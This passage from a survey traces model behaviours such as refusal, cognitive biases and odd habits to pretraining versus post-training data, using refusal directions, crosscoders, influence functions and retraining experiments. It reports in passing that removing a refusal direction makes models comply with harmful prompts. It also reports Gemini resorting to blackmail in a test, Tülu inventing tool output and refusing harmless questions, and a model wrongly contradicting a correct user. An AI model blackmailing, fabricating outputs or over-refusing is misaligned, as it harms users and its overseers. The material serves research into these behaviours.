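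If post-training merely strengthened an existing mechanism, different training methods should produce similar refusal directions from the same base model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse using three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and a form of preference optimisation. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods, and SFT on reasoning differed most. The two kinds of SFT used matched sets of prompts, but preference optimisation used a different number, so part of its effect may come from the data.

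Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the concept of harm comes from pretraining, because changing activations in even the earliest layers affected refusals. This is weak evidence. The earliest layers mostly carry the words of the prompt, so changing their activations would affect the answer wherever the concept of harm came from. The stability of moral content in Olmo 3 is better evidence for the same conclusion.

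A finding from Labunets helps explain why refusal depends on so few directions. When a model trains on a refusal that begins with "I", the update pushes its final activations towards the output for "I". If most refusals begin the same way, most updates push in a similar direction. Labunets trained copies of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. The more varied the openings, the less a single direction accounted for the refusals.

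The result makes it harder to infer from similar refusal directions that a chat model inherited its direction from the base model. A base model trained on thousands of stock refusals and a chat model trained on more of them could develop similar directions because the wording is similar. Post-training might have produced much the same direction even if the base model had lacked one.

### Refusals written into pretraining

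Some developers teach refusal during pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned web pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. It also filtered out unsafe pages, rewrote others as educational or cautionary text, and added tags that mark harmful content.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of these ingredients. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, then repeated the test after removing a direction meant to control refusal. The version with filtered and rewritten text, but no refusal conversations or tags, at first refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but complied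 with many of them after the removal. The version with all the ingredients kept refusing almost as often as before.

Agnihotri and colleagues' method leaves it uncertain whether safety training spread over several kinds of pretraining data produces refusals that don't depend on one direction. They subtracted the mean activation for harmful prompts from the harmful activations, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the direction along which the remaining activations varied most. Those subtractions remove the difference between the two means, which Arditi and colleagues used as the refusal direction. If a model keeps refusing after the chosen direction is removed, its refusal mechanism may therefore be more widely distributed, or that direction may have had little to do with refusal.

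The paper is also inconsistent about the refusal conversations. Its results section says that adding them to the rewritten text made the removal less effective, but its conclusion calls "refusal-only" training easy to neutralise. None of the six versions used refusal conversations alone. The test also had only 50 harmful prompts, so a refusal rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and small differences between versions could be due to chance.

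### Comparing thousands of features at once

A refusal direction is a single difference between two averages, and that difference can combine several mechanisms that work together. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second, smaller network, breaks activations into finer parts. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many features correspond to recognisable things, such as a language or a kind of request.

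One way to compare two models is to learn features from the base model and see how well they describe the chat model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this for Gemma. Features learned from the base model reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and training the autoencoder further on chat data raised this to 0.98. So features the base model already had can describe most of the direction. But the direction may be a new combination of those features, one the base model never used to refuse a request. Marks and colleagues rely on this kind of transfer in their argument for the persona selection model, so the same caution applies there.

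A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models together. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how it works. On a given text, feature j has a single strength fⱼ but a separate direction in each model:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

If the base model has no use for a feature, the length of its direction there should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore classify features by comparing the two lengths:

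Δ = ½ × [1 + (|d(chat)| − |d(base)|) / max(|d(chat)|, |d(base)|)]

A value near 1 suggests that the feature exists only in the chat model, and a value near 0 suggests that it exists only in the base model. Both models use the feature about equally when the value is around 0.5.

In practice, a shared feature can easily look new. To keep the number of active features small, the original crosscoder adds a penalty to its training loss that grows with the strength of each feature and the length of its directions. The following simplified example uses invented numbers. A feature has a true length of 2 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and is active at a strength of 1. For each model, the crosscoder chooses a length b that minimises

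(true length − b)² + 2b

The best choice is one less than the true length, which gives 1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. Δ is then 1 instead of the 0.75 that the true lengths would give, so the feature looks as if post-training created it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder stores the same concept twice, once as a chat-only feature and once through other features in the base model. This can happen because two separate entries can incur the same penalty as one shared entry.

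To detect both errors, they calculate how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. For each model, they find the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that fits that model's activations best, and take the ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

The ratio should be near 0 for a feature that is really new and near 1 for a shared one. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 features classed as chat-only, and most failed this kind of check. A different version, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and instead keeps the strongest features in each batch of text, and most of its chat-only features passed.

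Several of those features concerned refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions and another to unethical remarks based on stereotypes, which suggests that chat training gave Gemma more than one trigger for refusing. To test how much the features contribute to the difference between the two models, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. Near the start of a response, the half that ranked as most specific to the chat model closed about 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the other half closed 6%.

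Even these features may not be new mechanisms. About 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. A base model that never learned those tokens can't have features for them, but it may have learned a similar response to plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. Minder and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different text.

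Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that the standard version is biased towards shared features, because an entry that helps describe both models reduces the loss more than one that helps describe only one. The count of shared and new features therefore depends partly on the crosscoder's design, and checking individual features, as Minder and colleagues did, is safer than reporting the proportion.

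### Why a shared mechanism doesn't settle the origin

Even if a base model and its chat version used exactly the same refusal direction, this wouldn't show that pretraining was enough to produce the chat model's refusals, because a mechanism can be present but rarely active. The base models in the 2024 experiment refused about half as often as their chat versions, and Llama 3.1's base model refused about a fifth as often. If the direction were the same, post-training would have amplified or selected refusal, in the terms used earlier.

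When researchers add a chat model's refusal direction to a base model, they use a vector calculated from a post-trained model and choose how strongly to apply it. The base model then refuses, which shows that its later layers can turn this activation into a refusal. But the test doesn't show that a harmful request would produce the activation in the base model without this intervention. Post-training may have taught the model to connect harmful requests to this activation.

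A shared mechanism also doesn't show that the earlier stage was necessary. Labunets's experiment suggests that training on stock refusals can by itself concentrate refusal in a few directions. If both stages contain such refusals, either could be enough to produce the mechanism.

A new refusal direction also doesn't show that refusal comes entirely from post-training. Olmo 3's direction is mostly new, but the model would probably need to recognise harmful requests to refuse them selectively, and much of what it needs for that seems to come from before post-training. Most likely, pretraining supplies most of the knowledge of what is harmful, and post-training makes refusal the usual response to it, partly through new features. Base models vary widely in how often they already refuse harmful requests, from almost never in OLMo 2 1B to about half the time in LLaMA 1.

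## Tracing a behaviour to particular training documents

Researchers who find a new refusal mechanism after post-training still don't know which training examples produced it. If they have access to the training data, they can look for those examples by searching for text that matches the model's output, or by estimating how the output would change if a document had been left out of training.

### Matching the output to the corpus

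Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches an OLMo model's entire training data for pieces of its answer. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, and the tool ignores any that is part of a longer match.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens and prefers the smallest products, which favours long stretches with rare words.
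3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, picking at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by the words they share with the prompt and answer, using a standard search formula called BM25.

The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. It took about 4.5 seconds to find the matching documents for an average answer of 458 tokens.

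A match also shows which training stage's data contains the text. When OLMo solved a maths competition problem, the tool found one line of OLMo's calculation word for word in the post-training data. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output.

Raw match counts can also mislead because the training stages differ so much in size. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, 34 billion of midtraining data and 1.6 billion of post-training data. Suppose a stock refusal appears in 100,000 pretraining documents and 1,000 post-training examples. Ten of these matches picked at random would include a post-training example only about 10% of the time, even though the refusal is about 29 times as common per token in the post-training data. Researchers should therefore count matches separately for each stage and divide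 by the stage's size. The midtraining index also leaves out sources that were already in the pretraining data, so the model may have seen a match labelled "pretraining" again during midtraining.

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and found that it performed much worse than a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens. A habit like flattery has no fixed wording, so text matching is better suited to tracing catchphrases than behaviours of this kind.

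### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, don't depend on wording. They estimate the effect of removing a document z from training without retraining the model:

change in f if z is removed ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is some measure of behaviour, such as the loss on a particular answer, N is the number of training documents, and θ is the finished model's weights. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

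- **∇L(z, θ)** is the gradient of the loss on the document. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, which is where the weights would tend to drift without the document.
- **H⁻¹** turns this tendency into an actual shift. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change in the weights. Its inverse allows a large shift where resistance is weak and a small one where it is strong.
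- **∇f(θ)** converts the shift in the weights into a change in behaviour.

If f is the loss on an answer, a positive result means that removing the document would make the answer less likely, so the document supported it.

Take an invented model with only two weights. H has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so H⁻¹ has 0.25 and 2. The answer's gradient is (1, 1), a pretraining page's is (4, 1) and a fine-tuning example's is (1, 2). Before dividing by N, their scores are

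page: (1 × 0.25 × 4) + (1 × 2 × 1) = 3

fine-tuning example: (1 × 0.25 × 1) + (1 × 2 × 2) = 4.25

If we had left out H⁻¹ and just multiplied the gradients, the page would have ranked first, with a score of 5 against 3. Its gradient is large for the first weight, but changing that weight would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data.

### Making the calculation affordable

This calculation is enormous for a real model. A single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*), and H is far larger because it has an entry for every pair of weights.

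*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply an approximation called EK-FAC to this problem. EK-FAC treats each layer separately, replacing the layer's large matrix with a product of two small ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. EK-FAC then rescales each direction to match the measured size of the gradients. Researchers also add a small constant, known as damping, to the resistance in every direction, because dividing by a value near zero would produce huge scores.

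The largest model in that work had 52 billion parameters, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). But Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, and they point out that their results concern which responses a model could already give before fine-tuning, not why the final assistant gives a particular one.

Heo and colleagues reduced the storage needed for each example's gradient. They keep only the gradient's most useful directions and store the sign of each coordinate as a single bit, plus a scale for each part of the network. They tested this on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters after SFT. With less than 16 KB per example, their rankings matched the uncompressed EK-FAC scores about as well as those of other compression methods that used over 100 times as much storage. They didn't check whether EK-FAC predicts the effects of retraining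 for models this large.

The highest-ranked documents may not look like the behaviour, either. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took items that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, and checked whether the ten highest-ranked documents contained the pattern or fact. For one pattern, up to 86% did. For sentences like "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although simple text matching found the right sentences every time. For facts, at most 35% did.

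Many of the other documents were still related. For instance, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Similarly, the documents that most influence a refusal may contain no refusals, so it is hard to judge a list of the most influential documents by reading it.

### When training has several stages

The influence formula assumes that training has one objective and has reached its minimum. Language models are trained on several objectives in turn, and training usually stops before reaching the minimum of any of them. If a researcher pools the pretraining and SFT data, the formula treats the final weights as optimal for both, even though SFT may have made the model worse at predicting its pretraining text.

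The formula also doesn't account for when a document appeared in training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that literature did more to move models towards their final weights early in pretraining, while scientific and technical text became more influential later.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, instead follow a document's effect forward through training. If a document shifts the weights slightly, each later training step multiplies that shift by (I − ηH), where η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Tracking every step of a long run is very expensive, so their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and uses an average H and η for each. For a pretraining document in a model with two stages, this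 gives

change in f ≈ (1/N₁) · ∇fᵀ · exp(−η₂K₂H₂) · [I − exp(−η₁K₁H₁)] H₁⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Subscripts 1 and 2 mark pretraining and fine-tuning, and K is the number of steps in each stage. The part with H₁ is the shift the document causes by the end of pretraining, and exp(−η₂K₂H₂) is the share of that shift that remains after fine-tuning.

Suppose that the earlier values of H describe pretraining in the two-weight model, and that pretraining ran long enough to settle. Removing the page then shifts the weights by (1, 2). In fine-tuning, let η₂K₂ be 1 and let H₂ have 0.1 and 2.3 on its diagonal. About 90% of the first shift survives and 10% of the second, so the page's score falls from 3 to 1.1. The fine-tuning example acts only during the second stage:

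| | Gradients alone | One-stage formula | Stage by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining page | 5 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuning example | 3 | 4.25 | 1.7 |

We still have to divide each score by the number of documents in its stage. With a million pages and a thousand fine-tuning examples, a single example has more than a thousand times the effect of a single page. But 100,000 such pages would together have an effect of 0.11, and 100 examples 0.17. A list of the top documents could consist entirely of fine-tuning examples even when pretraining contributes nearly as much. To compare stages, researchers should add up the scores within each one, although the sums will be wrong where documents are redundant.

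Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on image classifiers that they trained on one dataset and then on another. SOURCE predicted the effect of removing images from the first dataset better than ordinary influence functions did. The largest language model in their experiments was a version of GPT-2 with 120 million parameters, which they trained in a single stage.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, handle two stages without intermediate checkpoints. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to where pretraining left them, and use one Hessian for each stage:

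score = ∇fᵀ (H₂ + αI)⁻¹ H₁⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The constant α sets how strongly the fine-tuned weights are kept close to the pretrained ones. In the two pairs of models checked, fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8% of their original size. In a test of tracing facts in a model with 560 million parameters, the two-stage formula found the right sentences more often than the one-stage version, but only with little damping, and it was still far from perfect. In one example, a model wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China. The top-ranked article said they were not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie from Kyoto.

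This method is better for ranking pretraining documents than for comparing stages. The researchers choose α after training, and the score leaves out a factor of α that a full derivation would include. That factor doesn't change the order of the pretraining documents, but it changes how large their influence looks relative to that of SFT examples.

### Following every step

MAGIC, a 2025 method, works backwards through every update of a training run to predict how removing any set of documents would change a given behaviour. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes about as much computation for each behaviour as the training itself.

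Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared MAGIC with three cheaper methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2, retrained it 400 times and calculated how well each method's predictions matched the real results:

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final checkpoint | 0.26 |
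| TrackStar | The final checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC's result holds for a short fine-tuning run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied the same method to the full training of an 86-million-parameter model, and the numbers in the calculation grew too large for the computer to handle. Even with their size limited, the correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model. MAGIC can therefore compare examples within a short stage, but it can't yet reliably compare a page from early pretraining with an SFT example.

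Tracing a behaviour to its training data is even harder for RL, because the model learns from its own responses and there is no fixed set of documents to remove. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls RL a critical gap in this research.

### Odd habits from fine-tuning data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that particular documents can give a model a habit late in training. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach something specific. A chunk can also contain accidental patterns. For example, if most of the formally worded prompts come from a coding dataset, a model may learn to answer formal prompts with code.

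The researchers built a tool called SURF to find such habits. It starts with a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five features each. A judge scores the responses from 0 to 100, and features that appear in high-scoring failures are more likely to be used in the next round. SURF found failures in every model tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

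The training data of most of these models is secret, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's post-trained version of Llama 3.1. Their second tool, TURF, works as follows:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the SFT data and ten of every response. TURF groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters.
2. For a response that went wrong, one model describes it without knowing what the failure was. Another then picks the descriptions that best explain the failure.
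3. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the SFT data.
4. It counts which clusters the matching prompts belong to. The feature of the failed prompt with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3's habit of answering formal language with code had a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the SFT data, with 85% of those uses in one coding dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes said that the Allen Institute had made other companies' models, and TURF traced this to some 220 prompts about Tülu's own identity, out of 940,000. A simple keyword search explained why Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, as it found several SFT examples of refusals to give technical details of that phone.

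TURF searches only SFT data, so it cannot trace a behaviour to an earlier stage of training. The counts also have no baseline, so a feature that is common throughout the data could score highly for almost any behaviour.

Murray and colleagues therefore tested two habits by changing the SFT data and retraining. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 SFT examples. When the researchers deleted the phrase but kept the rest of each example, the retrained model never used it on such problems. This is strong evidence that pretraining alone doesn't produce the habit.

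The other habit was denying true facts. About 250 SFT examples reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding examples that accept true claims, made this error less common, and the models still rejected over 90% of false claims. The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that dataset also reduced the error, so the habit came partly from examples that didn't mention inventions.

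To see what later training did to such habits, the researchers added a suspected trigger to ordinary prompts and measured

strength of habit = rate with the trigger − rate without it

They report this for three habits in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after RL. The model gave very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, left out any introduction when the prompt contained "Write a Python function", and used a particular style of solution for mathematics problems with a long backstory. Some habits grew stronger and some weaker, and the researchers found no way to predict which, but the habits generally didn't disappear.

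A mathematics dataset had taught Tülu 3 to write code for a calculation tool it didn't have and then make up the tool's output. Putting a problem into LaTeX, a format for typesetting formulas, made the final model do this 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. The habit survived RL on mathematics, which is surprising because that training rewards correct answers and the habit causes wrong ones.

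SFT here mostly *selected* behaviours, in the sense used earlier. Llama 3.1 could presumably already write code and contradict people, and SFT on Tülu's data taught it to do so in the wrong situations. The same data could affect another model earlier in training. Olmo 3 was trained on some of Tülu 3's SFT data during midtraining, so if it has one of these habits, it may have learned it before post-training began.

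### Checking a trace

A trace is a hypothesis about what would happen without certain documents, so researchers can test it by removing them and retraining. Removing any data changes a model a little, so they should also retrain without the same amount of randomly chosen data. Quirke and colleagues made this comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on text about biosecurity and other hazardous subjects. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest MAGIC scores raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

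Random removal is a fairly weak baseline, since a keyword search for "virus" might beat it too. Quirke and colleagues also describe a harder test from 2025 that used their software to trace emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow from narrow training. Removing the traced examples reduced the misconduct as much as removing those flagged by a leading classifier of harmful text, and in some cases more. For a claim about refusal, a good comparison would be to remove other refusals with low influence scores.

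If removing the top-ranked documents changes nothing, the trace may still be right. Deleting 1,000 of the 100,000 examples that contain "I hope it is correct" would probably make little difference, because the other 99,000 teach the same thing. A better test is to remove increasing numbers of documents and see when the behaviour changes. Researchers can also rewrite the documents, as Murray and colleagues did with that phrase. Rewriting keeps the subject and the amount of training almost the same. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same top-ranked SFT examples, and notes that influence scores can predict the effects of such changes poorly.

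Testing pretraining documents takes more work because researchers have to repeat every later stage too, as in the full retraining experiments of the next section. They can also use the documents to train a model that lacks the behaviour, to find out whether the documents are enough to produce it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced documents to particular internal parts of a model, then tested both removing and adding those documents during pretraining.

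## Retraining with one stage changed at a time

Removing traced documents and retraining is one case of a more general test. Researchers can train two models that differ in only one stage, or only in the data for that stage, and compare their behaviour. They can then observe what the model would have been like otherwise instead of estimating it. This is the strongest available test of where a behaviour came from, as long as nothing else differs.

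### Keeping everything else the same

That condition is hard to meet. Deleting examples shortens training and slightly changes the learning rates at which the model trains on the remaining ones. Replacing each deleted example with another of the same length keeps the number of tokens fixed and leaves all the other examples at the same points in training.

Models trained with the same recipe can also differ by chance, largely because of the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights. Researchers therefore repeat each version with several seeds and check whether the difference between two recipes is large compared with the differences between seeds.

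To compare the influence of two stages, researchers can cross them. They take two base models, A and B, and two fine-tuning sets, 1 and 2, and train all four combinations. For any measure of behaviour,

effect of base model = ½ [(A1 − B1) + (A2 − B2)]

effect of fine-tuning data = ½ [(A1 − A2) + (B1 − B2)]

A1 will resemble A2 if the behaviour comes mainly from the base model, and B1 if it comes mainly from the fine-tuning data.

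A different design keeps the data the same and moves it to another stage, which tests whether timing matters.

### Cognitive biases in crossed models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used the crossed design to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B (an older model from Google), separately on Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and on Flan. They trained each combination with three seeds, which gave 12 models.

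They tested 32 biases, most of them with 1,000 pairs of prompts. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of some equipment to allocate to a new testing protocol. The other prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. In simplified form, the score is

bias = k × (neutral answer − biased answer) / larger of the two

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a bias in the direction usual for people. If a model answers 50% to the neutral prompt and 80% to the other, its anchoring score is 0.375.

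These are the average scores for four of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the wording of a choice changes the answer) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief (judging a valid argument by how believable it is) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity (giving bad news more weight) | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Endowment (overvaluing what one owns) | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

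The base model has an effect of about 0.38 on framing, compared with about 0.04 for the fine-tuning data. For negativity, the measured effect is 0.09 for the base model and 0.38 for the data, but results vary so much between seeds that three per combination are too few to show which effect is larger. The endowment scores suggest that the effect of the data depends on the base model, since using Tulu-2 instead of Flan lowers OLMo's score by 0.40 and raises T5's by 0.12.

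To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked which models lie close together. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b is the average distance to models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means hardly any grouping.

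| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The models group by base model more than by fine-tuning data. Models with different base models are about 12% further apart than models with the same one, compared with 4% for fine-tuning data. The silhouette score of 0.1 is low, so most of the variation between models has little to do with either grouping. These numbers support a weaker claim than Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion that biases come primarily from pretraining.

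Some of the difference between retrained models comes from the random seed. Three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. The same three models scored 0.45, 0.46 and 0.45 on the MMLU exam. A researcher who had trained only one of them could have reported a bias in either direction, and its MMLU score would not have shown that the result depended on the seed.

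"Pretraining" here also includes architecture and size, since OLMo and T5 differ in both as well as in training text. With only two base models, the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

The fine-tuning was also modest. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. T5 scored −0.03 for belief bias before fine-tuning and an average of 0.10 after this light version. Flan-T5, which Google had trained fully on Flan, scored 0.50. Heavier fine-tuning can evidently change a bias much more, so fine-tuning may contribute more to an ordinary assistant's biases than this experiment suggests.

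As a check, the researchers examined six fully fine-tuned models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. These also grouped more strongly by base model than by fine-tuning data (silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014). But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping would occur by chance one time in ten.

### Swapping only the answers

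Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes a crossed experiment that separates the prompts in the SFT data from the answers. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash four times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, each time with answers from a different source: Olmo's original data, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

The experiment covered three habits of the ordinary Gemini model. It sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, it expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, and it resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when the training answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's data. Since the base model and the prompts were the same, the answers must account for most of the difference.

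The distress followed a different pattern. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's, but the source of the answers hardly affected it. After training on Olmo's data, Gemini's base model also showed clearly more distress than Olmo's base model, which suggests that pretraining contributed to it. So even within one model, which stage matters more depends on the behaviour.

The team then changed the answers to only some of the prompts. In 540 of the 10,000, Gemini or Olmo had role-played in its answer. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the blackmail, and the reverse largely prevented it. But when the team deleted the 540 prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, the blackmail remained. The team found the same pattern for the date confusion, using 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date.

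A researcher who had only tried deleting the role-playing examples would have concluded that they were irrelevant. Presumably Gemini's other answers contain milder traces of the same tendency, and the model learns the tendency from these unless it is also trained on better examples, which the replacement answers provide. The team calls these results preliminary and doesn't mention repeating the runs with different seeds, so the exact rates could easily change.

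### The same data, earlier or later

In the midtraining experiments mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues compared each specialised mix with a control that continued on web text for the same number of tokens. They repeated the final fine-tuning with five seeds. In their 1-billion-parameter model, adding code in midtraining lowered the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, and adding mathematics lowered the loss after fine-tuning on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. The Flan instruction mix left the loss after fine-tuning on LIMA's conversations unchanged at 3.316.

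The researchers attribute this pattern to how closely the midtraining data resembles the fine-tuning data. They measured this resemblance by comparing how often each token occurs in the two datasets, and in their smallest models it had a correlation of 0.87 with the gains.

However, the mixes differed in timing and proportions as well as content. Code entered training at step 6,000 of about 61,000, mathematics at 20,000 and Flan at 40,000, starting points the researchers chose to avoid repeating data. Code made up 20% of its mix, but Flan only 5%. Since timing and share mattered so much for code, Flan's weak result could be due to its late start or its small share.

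Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, moved the same data between stages. Their main experiments used a model with 135 million parameters and had three steps:

1. Pretrain on about 10 billion tokens of web text, and mix in a share λ of a specialised dataset, such as texts about music.
2. Post-train on the music dataset until the loss on held-out music texts stops improving.
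3. Fine-tune on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry.

After the second step, the models predicted music texts about equally well, whatever the value of λ. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. Testing them on music texts only at the end of post-training would have missed this effect of the pretraining data.

In that experiment, the models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran another version in which every model saw each music text exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Models that saw more of these texts in pretraining now did worse on music straight after post-training, because fewer texts were left for that stage, but they retained more of what they had learned after training on chemistry. Retention was best when at least some of the music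 data was in pretraining.

They explain this with a simplified network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Suppose a pattern found only in music texts has strength β, and music makes up a fraction α of the pretraining data. The pattern's strength in pretraining is then αβ. If this is above some threshold, the network learns the pattern separately, and later training on chemistry doesn't change it because chemistry texts never activate it. If the network hasn't learned the pattern by the end of pretraining, it can't do so afterwards. Post-training then has to adjust patterns that chemistry also uses, and the chemistry training overwrites them.

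The explanation depends on the later data never activating the special patterns. That may be reasonable for music and chemistry, but developers usually fine-tune assistants on more conversations. Feng and colleagues also measured only prediction loss and used only supervised fine-tuning in the last step, so we don't know whether behaviours such as refusals would survive RL better if they were trained early rather than late. But *Mix Early, Forget Less* reports a similar benefit for instruction tuning when relevant data made up a few per cent of the pretraining mix. According to Feng and colleagues, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that safety measures such as rephrasing harmful web pages had a larger effect when they began earlier in pretraining.

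An assistant's behaviour can survive fine-tuning on unrelated data because of how post-training taught it, so its survival doesn't show that it came from pretraining. Feng and colleagues found that retention also improved when they mixed 1% of web text into post-training, or randomly switched off parts of the network during it.

### Values and the order of post-training

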